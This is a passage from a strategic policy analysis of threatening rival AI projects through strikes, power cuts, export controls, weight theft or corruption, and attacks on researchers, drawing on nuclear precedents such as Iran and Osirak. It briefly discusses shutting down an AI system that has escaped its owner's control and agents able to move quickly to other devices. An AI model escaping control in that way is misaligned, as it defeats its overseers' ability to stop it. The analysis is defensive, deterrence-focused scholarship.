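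In these cases, the consequences of attacking, including condemnation, clearly mattered, which seems to contradict Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding. This may be partly because countries consider an attack when they fear another country's bomb, then decide against it because they fear the consequences. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics also cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they cannot show how an attacker would weigh nuclear retaliation.

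### Whether the threats deterred anyone

The raids on Osirak and al-Kibar are weak tests of deterrence because both were surprise attacks. Syria, for example, had kept its reactor secret and presumably thought Israel did not know about it.

Iran is a better test. American and Israeli leaders publicly threatened its nuclear program for more than a decade, but that did not stop it from enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Iran did not build a bomb, and the threat of attack may be one reason. Braut-Hegghammer thought in 2011 that Iran's leaders had not agreed among themselves to build one.

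After June 2025, Iran could hardly doubt that its enemies would carry out their threats. In the earlier calculation for AI projects, this would mean that *w*, the chance that the threat is carried out, had risen almost to one. Even so, American intelligence analysts concluded in July 2026 that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported that Iran vowed in November not to part with a "single particle" of its enriched material.

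One possible reason is that a threat works only if the target expects to escape the punishment by giving in. Israel began its 2025 campaign two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. In November 2026 the United States launched new strikes while President Trump was claiming progress in talks (Euronews, *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks*, 2026). An Iranian leader could reasonably conclude that negotiating offered little protection against attack.

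The record probably makes threats look less effective than they are, because a government that drops a nuclear program out of fear leaves little evidence of its reasons. Still, the clearest successes combined pressure with an offer. North Korea froze its program in 1994 in return for concessions, and Braut-Hegghammer notes that Iran, Iraq and Libya each offered at some point to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States.

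### How far the record applies to AI

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison between MAIM and American action against Iran is strongest for physical facilities. A large AI training project, like an enrichment program, depends on expensive equipment at identifiable sites. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier data centers are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. An AI power would therefore find it harder to copy Iran's response, although it could still spread its chips over more sites.

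In other respects, the leading AI countries are much more like Iran than Syria. They have many facilities and many people who know how to replace what they lose. On Braut-Hegghammer's scale, attacks on such countries are the most likely to backfire. An attacker would also have worse information. Before the bombing, inspectors had estimated Iran's highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but no international body keeps a comparable account of any country's chips or models.

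Delay may be more useful against an AI project than against a nuclear program, because a few months could erase a rival's lead. Israel wanted Iraq and Iran never to have the bomb, so it would have to act again each time a delay ended.

The comparison with AI projects is weakest on retaliation. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked them, but the most likely targets of an attack on AI belong to the United States and China, which both have them. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear facilities in Fuhrmann's survey came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed by a wide margin. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet program in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking China's in 1969, but neither government went ahead.

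A Chinese attack on American AI, the case that writers on MAIM discuss most often, also has no precedent. In Fuhrmann's survey, all the countries without nuclear weapons that were struck were undemocratic.

Nuclear-armed states might still attack each other's AI projects. Johnson's advisers let China test a nuclear weapon partly because they thought the United States could tolerate a small Chinese arsenal. A government that expected a rival's AI to disarm or dominate it might not think it could tolerate that, and Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments accept substantial harm to themselves to stop a nuclear program they fear enough.

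## Threatening data centers, chips and their power supply

Israel set back Syria's nuclear program by destroying a single reactor, which Syria never rebuilt. The nearest equivalent in an AI project is the data center, and the best-known proposals for threatening such projects focus on it. The comparison holds only if the project depends on a few sites that its owner can't quickly replace or do without.

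### Who has proposed it

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* proposed airstrikes to enforce a treaty. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and track every specialized chip sold. The airstrike came last on this list, for a case in which a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips. He wrote that governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. MIRI points out that the proposal assumes both that outsiders can detect some level of progress and that stopping a project at that level would keep anyone from building smarter-than-human AI. The ban would have bound the countries enforcing it, so none of them could have used the threat to protect its own lead.

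Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a strategy that needs no treaty, and they include "physical damage that disables AI infrastructure" among the ways to stop a project. Delaney takes this to include strikes on the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. The three also consider sabotage relatively easy, and much of the disagreement about data centers is over that claim.

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at CNAS, brought the idea closer to American policy with *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. The executive summary is cautious and doesn't mention strikes. It recommends an exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. It also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, which would make it hard for a government to know when to intervene.

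Press accounts were much blunter. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." It also quotes passages suggesting that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Some coverage conflated the report with remarks Stokes made at an online event on September 3, where he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures.

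The summary and the press accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Describing what a country that had fallen behind could do is very different from advising it to do so, and an exercise might well conclude that strikes would fail. Stokes wants Washington to study attacks on Chinese data centers as one option, and he accepts that they could lead to a general war. The arms analyst William Hartung thought even this went too far. He said it would be the height of recklessness to strike data centers because of how China might one day use them.

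### The case for these targets

Data centers are large, visible, expensive and slow to replace, and a dangerous AI project depends on them directly. An earlier report from the same think tank, CNAS (2025), describes the current path to breakthrough AI as amassing specialized chips in massive data centers. A company can't hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city the way it can hide a new algorithm on a laptop. Even a research group, Epoch AI, can track the largest sites using commercial satellite images and public documents such as building permits.

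*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers a sample of 500 systems. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power. The chips had cost about $7 billion. The United States had about 75 percent of the sample's computing performance, and China had about 15 percent. The sample left out many systems, and companies have since built much larger ones than Colossus.

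Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

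This gap makes the two countries vulnerable in different ways. An American company that lost its largest site would lose a great deal at once, but it could order replacement chips from the world's most productive supplier. China would lose less at any one site but would probably take longer to replace what it lost. An American planner would also find it harder to tell a dangerous Chinese project from an ordinary one by size alone, because China's best site might be much smaller than the largest American ones.

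Threatening the data center where a company is training a dangerous model targets the project directly. Destroying the data center would interrupt the training, whereas destroying a chip factory would leave existing chips running, and blockading a port would leave the project running. If the model had already escaped its owner's control, destroying the data center might still shut it down, provided no copy was running elsewhere.

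### How many sites an attacker would have to destroy

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues object that the threat isn't believable because there are too many targets. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their judgment that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The number of data centers an attacker would need to hit depends on its goal. Suppose a country has five giant data centers, each with a tenth of its compute, and 200 smaller ones that share the other half equally. Destroying the five giants would halve the country's compute. To destroy 90 percent, the attacker would also have to hit 160 of the smaller sites. In this invented example, five attacks could badly hurt the country's largest project, but ending the country's AI development would take a campaign that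 looked like a full-scale war.

The RAND objection is weaker if the largest sites hold more of a country's compute, but no public source gives the distribution across sites for either country. Hendrycks and his co-authors could also reply that they want to stop one destabilizing project, which might occupy only a few sites. But the owner would move the project to the surviving chips, so an attacker would have to consider all the chips the owner could reassign, including those that other companies operate.

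Distributed training makes this easier for the owner. Chips working on the same model normally have to exchange results after every small step of training, which is why companies put them in one building with fast connections. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) tested a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes and start again from the result. With eight groups, the method performed about as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. The models were small, but companies were already spreading out their training in less radical ways. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers.

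A training run spread over ten buildings can still be detected, because each building needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a good connection to the others. But destroying one of the ten removes only a tenth of the owner's capacity, and the run continues, whereas destroying a single giant site would stop the run at least until the owner found other chips. MIRI adds that the hardware may be of different makes and belong to different organizations, so a cyberattack that worked at one site might not work at the next, and owners could switch off the remaining machines before the damage spread.

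The other obvious defense is to build underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier data centers are too big and hot for this to be practical, and physics supports them on heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt site has to release about a gigawatt of heat at the surface, where a satellite can see it. A bunker might therefore protect the chips better than it would hide them. It would also take longer to build than an ordinary data center, and a project that waited for one would fall behind rivals that built above ground.

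### How much time the loss of compute would cost

The strongest argument against relying on attacks like these is that the surviving chips keep getting more useful, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many different tests of AI systems on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. It estimates that reaching a given score took about six times less compute each year.

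This gives a rough way to convert lost chips into lost time. If an attack destroys a fraction *f* of a project's compute, the owner doesn't replace any of it, and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the number of months until the project is back where it was is:

12 × ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With *g* equal to 6, losing half the compute delays the project by 4.6 months, and losing 90 percent delays it by about 15 months. The table adds two other rates of improvement.

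| Compute destroyed | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Thirty-six-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 90% | 25.2 months | 15.4 months | 7.7 months |
| 99% | 50.3 months | 30.8 months | 15.4 months |

In the imaginary country with five giant sites, the first five attacks would therefore cause a delay of 4.6 months. The next 160 would add 10.8 months, or about two days each. An attacker who wanted only to let a close rival catch up might stop after five. Keeping the technology from existing would require destroying nearly everything and then continuing to do so, since even a 99 percent loss would set the country back less than three years at the sixfold rate.

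The real delay could be shorter, since the owner would presumably rebuild. If its stock of chips started doubling every year right after the attack, efficiency and hardware together would grow twelvefold a year, and the delay would fall to 3.3 months for losing half the compute and 11.1 months for losing 90 percent. If the owner also reassigned chips from serving customers to the project, the project itself might lose no computing power.

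Other factors would make the delay longer. Researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so an attack that destroyed most of it would probably slow the improvements that would offset the loss. If the rate of improvement fell from sixfold to threefold a year, losing half the compute would set the project back 7.6 months instead of 4.6. The calculation also measures only the time needed to return to the old level. If the project would otherwise have kept adding chips, the attack would leave it further behind than that, relative both to where it would have been and to rivals that weren't attacked.

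The last column of the table is the most awkward for MAIM. It shows what would happen if AI systems took over the research and doubled its pace, so that two years of improvement arrived in one. Efficiency would then grow thirty-six-fold a year, and every delay would be half as long. An intelligence recursion, which is the red line Hendrycks suggests, would produce roughly this situation. Attacking after the recursion began would therefore gain half the delay of the same attack made earlier, and less than half if the recursion more than doubled the pace of research. However, a recursion runs on chips, so destroying most of them might slow it more than it would slow a team of human researchers, who can keep thinking without them.

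### Whether the threat weakens with time

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest that frontier models need less compute than outsiders had assumed. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that improvements in algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do.

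Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a good AI chip from a few years ago. Training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations would then occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. That cluster is large and expensive, but it has less than a sixth of the chips Colossus had in March 2025. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with 5,000 chips a year later, and with about 830 a year after that. Many universities and mid-sized companies could afford a cluster of 830 chips, and satellite images would not reveal it.

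On these figures, threatening large data centers can keep the world below a fixed level of AI capability for a few years at most, because after that many smaller sites will be able to reach the same level.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers use most of their chips for work other than the final training of a released model, such as trying out ideas, generating practice problems and running the AI systems that now do part of the research. A company that lost its chips would find it hard to stay at the frontier even if its next model needed few of them. But experiments can run in different buildings and at different times, so a research program is easier to spread out than one enormous training run, and harder to stop by destroying a single site.

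In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also expects the path to become more varied. He predicts new approaches to training, and computing power that comes as much from how chips work together as from the chips themselves. If he is right, an attacker would have to watch more kinds of projects and would find it harder to tell which one mattered.

How quickly threats against compute lose their value depends on what the threatening state fears. If it fears losing control of any system above a certain level of capability, better algorithms steadily weaken the threat, because they let smaller projects reach that level. If it fears that one rival will get far ahead, the threat stays useful for longer. Both sides benefit from better algorithms if each can copy or rediscover the other's, so a country with half as many chips remains at a disadvantage however much the algorithms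 improve.

### Cutting off the power

An attack on the electricity supply might stop a data center without destroying it or its chips, and the owner could get the power back by giving in. In theory, this makes cutting the power a better bargaining tool than bombing the data center. The reason is the one Schelling gave about cities, that a threat works only while the target still has something to lose.

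Stopping a data center by disconnecting it from the grid is difficult in practice. Colgan and colleagues set out six ways to stop an AI system that has escaped its owner's control, starting with monitoring. They place disconnection last because it is the least precise and the most costly, and call it a weak backstop at best. They were writing about American officials and sites, so a foreign attacker would not face the legal obstacles they describe, but it would still face the physical ones, above all backup power.

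Backup generators eventually run out of fuel, so a long enough power cut would probably stop a training run, but little of the run's progress would be lost. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, and MIRI notes that they can go back to the last good one after an interruption. Ten days without electricity would therefore set a run back by about ten days plus the time it took to restart. Destroying half a project's chips causes a 4.6-month delay, and an attacker would have to cut power to the whole project for 4.6 months to match it. If the site shares a grid with a city, the city would also lose power for months.

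Threatening the power supply is even less effective against a model that has already been trained. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. They add that some AI agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Cutting the power to one building would do little to stop such an agent if it could move elsewhere first.

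If a company generates its own electricity, an attack on its power plant would not cut off the public's supply, and replacing the plant would probably take longer than repairing a grid connection.

### Data centers in other countries

American companies also build AI data centers abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such facilities may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

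Iran's attacks on Amazon and Oracle sites around the Gulf in 2026 showed that a state without nuclear weapons was willing to strike sites owned by companies from a nuclear superpower. The attacks are much weaker evidence about MAIM, because Iran was already at war with the United States and nobody has suggested that the attacks slowed the training of a frontier model.

A threat to bomb a rival's data center abroad is probably more believable than a threat to bomb one on its own soil. Bombing a building in the Gulf would kill fewer of the rival's citizens than bombing one in Tennessee and would not hit its territory, so its government would feel less pressure to respond with a major war. But the host country would have been attacked over a dispute between two other states, and it might have allies of its own.

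The attack would also achieve less. If a tenth of a company's compute were abroad, losing all of it would set the company back about three weeks at the sixfold rate. To stop the project, an attacker would also have to strike sites in the company's home country, where the risk of war is greatest. Attacks abroad would mostly punish the company or warn its government, unless the company had put its most important training there. Governments that host very large sites would then take on much of the danger of an AI race with little control over how it was run.

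### Drawing the line earlier

Most of these problems come from waiting until a project is advanced, so Abecassis would rather put the red line at chip manufacture or at the concentration of chips in large data centers. In MIRI's essay, he warns that a later line would allow a very short "breakout," the nuclear term for the time a country needs to go from permitted activities to a bomb. An AI system that writes ordinary software might be only a small step from one that develops a weapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal.

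The earlier line would keep an advanced project from starting, rather than leave it under threat until it did something dangerous. This is like limiting the number of centrifuges in a nuclear program instead of waiting to see whether anyone assembles a warhead.

A limit on concentration is the easier of the two to picture. Governments might agree that nobody may put more than 100,000 advanced chips on one site, or link that many across several sites. Construction would give months of warning, and an attack on a half-built data center might kill few people and leave banking systems running. Inspectors could also settle many of rivals' doubts by counting chips, which is much simpler than judging what a model can do. CNAS recommends that Washington have a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of frontier systems, which would help here.

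A fixed limit on chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 17,000 after one year, 2,800 after two and 460 after three to keep the same level of capability out of reach. Yudkowsky called for a ceiling that would fall over the years for this reason. But a state can hardly threaten to bomb every building that contains 460 chips, so a falling limit would eventually need either very intrusive inspections or some control over research into algorithms.

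The United States and China also already have data centers far larger than any limit that would satisfy Abecassis, so a threat to enforce such a limit would have to make them undo some of what they have built. Schelling thought that compelling a rival to undo something was usually harder than deterring it from starting, because the rival has to give way in public. An American president who dismantled Colossus 2 under a Chinese threat would be visibly giving in to a rival. A mutual agreement to dismantle sites at the same time would be less humiliating, but the threat would then be only part of the reason for dismantling them.

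There are fewer chip factories than data centers, and they take years to build. The most advanced ones depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Stopping production would slow a project only gradually. Suppose, as before, that efficiency grows sixfold a year and the stock of chips would otherwise double each year. A project that got no new chips for a year would end up about 3.3 months behind where it would have been, and would lose roughly another 3.3 months in each further year. Stopping production therefore suits a policy meant to last a decade better than an emergency response to one project. The same chips are used in ordinary research, medicine and business, so a ban on making them would do a lot of harm to work unrelated to superintelligence.

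### Export controls

Governments can keep chips from a rival without threatening its data centers. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules several times since. CNAS still recommends making sure that American technology and resources do not help China develop AI.

As a means of denial, export controls have one great advantage over a strike, which is that a government will undoubtedly use them. Refusing to sell chips kills nobody, and China is unlikely to start a war over it, so *w* in the earlier calculation is close to one. Their weakness is *q*, the chance of stopping the project, because the rival can smuggle chips, rent computing power in other countries, design more efficient models or make its own chips.

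Epoch AI's comparison is some evidence that the controls have had an effect. Chinese companies would presumably put more Nvidia chips in their data centers if they could buy them freely, and the shortage of good chips is the main reason Horinger is so far behind. It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused, since Huawei would have had trouble matching Nvidia anyway. The shortage also hasn't kept Chinese companies out of the competition. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American rules.

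Controls already in force also do little to deter, because China suffers from the chip shortage whether or not its laboratories do anything dangerous. Washington could turn the controls into leverage by offering to relax them in return for inspections or limits on certain kinds of research. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but he asked for a share of the revenue rather than restrictions on AI development.

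One-sided controls may strengthen the motive they are supposed to weaken. If China's leaders can't buy the best chips, they have more reason to think the United States will reach superintelligence first. That raises *r*, the chance that a rival wins, and so raises the value of finishing their own project. They also have more reason to pay for domestic factories, much as Iraq put more money and people into its nuclear program after losing Osirak. China's closest equivalent to chip controls is its hold over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, whose export it restricted in 2025. Those metals go into cars, wind turbines and fighter jets as well as data centers, so withholding them hurts an AI project mainly by hurting the economy around it.

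## Threatening researchers, model weights and know-how

A missile strike on a data center can't destroy knowledge that also exists elsewhere. A trained model is a file that can be copied, and the methods behind it survive in code, documents and people's memories. To deprive a rival of them, an attacker has to find every copy, or else settle for corrupting them or sharing them with others. Experienced researchers are harder to duplicate, but they are civilians, and killing them is a much graver act than breaking machines.

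### Destroying or corrupting a model

Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying any one copy of a model's weights, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying every copy is 59 percent if there are five and 12 percent if there are 20. A company that serves customers from many data centers needs a copy at each of them, and it can cheaply keep another on a disconnected drive. If it lost every copy, it could train the model again, because it would still have the chips, data and code. This would delay the project by roughly the length of the training run, or about three months in the earlier example of 30,000 chips.

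Corrupting a model can do more damage, because an owner who doesn't notice will copy the fault with the model. The owner could return to an earlier version, but only if it knew when the tampering began. Delaney suggests only claiming to have tampered with a model, but this would probably work less well the second time, after engineers had spent months looking for a flaw and found nothing.

Corrupting model weights is a poor choice for a government that mainly fears an accident, because a secretly altered model is harder to predict and its owner might still use it.

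### Stealing a model

Stealing a model's weights leaves the owner's copy intact, so the owner loses only exclusive access. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that doing so could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax.

Theft narrows the gap between rivals. Delaney thinks a country that could keep stealing models well into an intelligence explosion might therefore never fall far enough behind to need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work.

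A project is also less attractive to an owner who expects the model to be stolen. In the earlier calculation, a successful project was worth 100, it cost 10, and deterring it took an added punishment of 52.5. Suppose the owner now expects an 80 percent chance that its rival will steal the finished model, and a shared model would be worth only 40. The expected prize falls to 52, and the punishment needed falls to 21.3. But the risk of theft alone would not deter the owner, because the expected prize of 52 is still much larger than the cost of 10.

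Theft may narrow the gap only briefly. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it behind even with the same models. An owner with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of the model on research and would soon pull ahead again. The thief would have to keep stealing, and the owner would try to stop it after discovering the first theft. Theft is also awkward as a threat, because announcing it in advance would prompt the owner to improve its security.

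The main objection is that theft spreads the danger. The thief gets the weights without the company's monitoring and can retrain the model to ignore the limits its developers taught it. Others may then steal the thief's copy. If each holder had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of the model in a given year, the chance of at least one losing control that year would be about 10 percent with two holders and 23 percent with five. Theft also shortens the lead that a cautious developer might have used for safety tests.

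Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and Wildeford and Delaney support that part of their strategy. That goal is hard to reconcile with relying on theft to keep great powers evenly matched. A laboratory could in principle be secure against criminals and still vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, but it would have to judge both groups' abilities correctly, and AI is improving those abilities quickly.

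### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that such a model cannot have a kill switch. A threat against the weights can work only before publication, because afterward the developer can't recall the copies and so can't protect them by giving in.

After a model is published, a rival could still threaten the chips that run it on a large scale, or the project to build its successor. If a country used thousands of copies of a public model to do AI research, its data centers would be just as exposed as before. But threatening them would do nothing about the many smaller users.

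A government that expects an attack on its project might publish the model weights as a defense, or arrange for their release if the attack comes. Publication would remove much of a rival's reason to fear domination, but it would also give up the lead that the project was meant to provide. A rival worried about humans losing control of the AI would be more alarmed, and bombing could not undo the release.

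### Egypt's rocket engineers

Before the campaign against Iranian scientists, the best-known campaign against weapons scientists targeted West German engineers working for Egypt. It began in 1962. Egypt had hired the engineers, including veterans of Nazi Germany's rocket program, to build missiles that could reach Israel. According to The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, the missiles' guidance systems barely worked, and Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, believed that the project would collapse without the Germans.

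Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the project, disappeared that September. According to most accounts, Mossad killed him. A parcel bomb killed five Egyptian workers at a rocket factory, and attempts to kill two leading German engineers failed. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two Mossad agents for threatening an engineer's daughter. The scandal endangered Israel's improving relations with West Germany, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion halted the operation. Mossad's head, Isser Harel, resigned, and his successor thought Harel had overestimated the danger from the missiles.

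The Germans eventually left. Some accounts credit the campaign with driving them out by the end of 1963, but reports by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) suggest that it took longer. JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt*, which appeared after the Swiss trial, said that 500 were still working there and that Egypt had set aside more foreign currency for their work. In 1965, JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo* said that at least 80 had left in five months. It attributed the departures to low morale, Egypt's trouble paying salaries in hard currency, and financial offers from the West German government and industry. JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts* added that no German still held a senior post, although President Nasser was trying to recruit replacements.

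Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* quotes the journalist Ronen Bergman's judgment that nearly all the scientists accepted jobs in Germany, "perhaps in fear for their lives." Fear may well have made the offers more attractive. But the 80 departures came about two years after the attacks stopped, which suggests that money and diplomacy were major reasons the scientists left. By 1967 the program had stalled, and Egypt turned to the Soviet Union for missiles.

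Egypt was unusually vulnerable to this kind of pressure because its experts were foreigners on contracts, their prosperous home country wanted them back, and Egypt had few people who could replace them.

### Iran's nuclear scientists

Iran's nuclear scientists were mostly Iranians working for their own government. USIP's *Israeli Sabotage of Iran's Nuclear Program* counts five assassinations between 2010 and 2020, which Iran usually blamed on Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six killings before June 2025, most of them in 2010–12 and 2020. The institute considers those losses disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term.

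In January 2011 Mossad's departing chief, Meir Dagan, said that Iran could not build a bomb before 2015. The Washington Times (2011) attributed Iran's difficulties to sabotage and American efforts as well as trouble buying equipment, so Dagan's estimate shows little about the effect of killing scientists. One intended victim, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, survived a car bomb in 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organization the next year. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leading figure in the weapons program, was shot dead in November 2020. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and restricting inspections, and by the following April Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Other disputes also drove the decision to enrich to that level, but the killing clearly didn't discourage it.

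The campaign of June 2025 was much larger. Israel named 11 nuclear scientists it had killed, including Abbasi-Davani. Using Israeli and Iranian sources, the institute identified 19 dead, but one was the wife of a target, and the institute could not link eight of the 19 to the weapons program. Majid Tajan Jari, a prominent AI researcher, died after an explosion across from his home, and it is not known whether Israel was targeting him. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in July 2026 that 20 Iranian nuclear experts had been killed over the past year, according to Yicai's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026).

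An Israeli ambassador quoted by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, said the killings had set the program back "several years." The institute thinks recovery may be much harder than before. Israel also threatened a far larger group of scientists, offered rewards to informants, and destroyed laboratories and a copy of the program's archive. The institute disputes that knowledge can't be destroyed, arguing that in a program so afraid of leaks, perhaps only a few people understood how the newest parts were meant to fit together.

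CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* argues that technical knowledge "does not go away" and that Iran could replace the scientists over time. The institute's own biographies partly support this view. The 11 men on Israel's list were 60 years old on average, ten had held university posts, and several had supervised students there for years. They had passed on much of their general expertise, though perhaps less of their experience managing a secret weapons program.

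The broadest evidence comes from two political scientists who have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a foreign state captured, threatened, injured or killed nuclear scientists. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, they conclude that such attacks may delay a program but are unlikely to end it, and could make a government want the weapon more. Iran may have thousands more scientists, and the dead can become martyrs who strengthen support for the program.

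Nobody can say how much of the delay to Iran's nuclear program since June 2025 came from the killing of its scientists, because Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants in the same campaign.

### Why killing AI researchers would achieve little

Delaney lists "frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers" among the things China might do to stop an American bid for superintelligence. He considers them less likely than cyberattacks or unattributed sabotage but more likely than missile strikes. He is forecasting how a frightened government might behave, not recommending it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's escalation ladder has no separate rung for killing people.

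The law protecting civilians is one reason to reject such attacks. Another is that they may remove few people compared with ordinary turnover. Suppose a country has 500 researchers who matter most to its frontier projects, and a tenth of them leave their jobs each year. Killing 14, the early estimate of the number killed in Iran in June 2025, would remove as many people as three and a half months of turnover. The most talented 14 would be harder to replace than the average 14, but AI companies don't concentrate knowledge the way Iran's weapons program apparently did. Their employees move between rivals, share code and have published much of the field's basic research. But a company that became more secretive to prevent theft would depend more on the few people who knew everything.

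Fear could cost the project more researchers than the killings themselves. If a fifth of the 500 quit, the country would lose 100 people. But the researchers might equally stay and accept bodyguards, especially if the public came to see their work as patriotic. A government that had been content to leave AI to private companies might take over the companies' research and speed it up.

Assassination is also a bad bargaining tool. The owner can't get a dead researcher back by complying, and an American president would find it very hard to make concessions to a government that was killing Americans at home. Some of the researchers might know how to keep the system under control, so their deaths could make an accident more likely.

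### Recruitment, visas and sanctions

A country can deprive a project of people more gently by offering them jobs, as West Germany did with the rocket engineers. Recruiting them can also strengthen the country that hires them. If one country has 300 leading researchers and its rival has 200, losing ten cuts the first country's lead from 100 to 90. If those ten move to the rival, the lead falls to 80.

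The United States has an advantage in recruiting, but it has made immigration harder. A 2020 order barred Chinese graduate students with links to their country's military research. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields, though President Trump soon said that Chinese students were welcome. That September he put a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The next month, China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers.

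These American restrictions could hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. A Chinese researcher whom the United States turns away may well join a Chinese laboratory.

Both governments also restrict what their own people may do. Since October 2022 the United States has required Americans to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. Other reports said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such rules protect a country's know-how and make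 its researchers harder for a rival to recruit.

Research on scientific cooperation gives reason to doubt that restrictions stop knowledge from spreading. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner 2026) examined China's scientific publications from 2018 to 2025 across 27 subject areas. It found that security rules made international collaboration harder but did not suppress it in sensitive fields, where the rules were meant to reduce it most. Scientists kept their most valuable partnerships and changed how they arranged and described them. The study covers published science, so it can't show how much the rules affect what companies keep secret.

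The restrictions also have a drawback for deterrence. Wagner and Simon (2026) argue in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* that a focus on security has sharply reduced US-Chinese cooperation and left the United States less able to see China's frontier work. A government that wants to threaten only dangerous projects needs to know which projects are dangerous, and visiting scientists are one of the cheaper sources of that information.

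Sanctions on individuals seem to achieve least against people who work for their own state. The United Nations sanctioned Abbasi-Davani in 2007, and he went on to run Iran's atomic energy organization. The United States sanctioned the physicist Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi in 2019, and he was still president of a large university system when Israel killed him. Losing access to foreign banks and travel might matter more to an AI researcher with savings abroad and job offers from several countries, but it could also convince the researcher that staying at home was the only option left.

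### What researchers are worth when AI does the research

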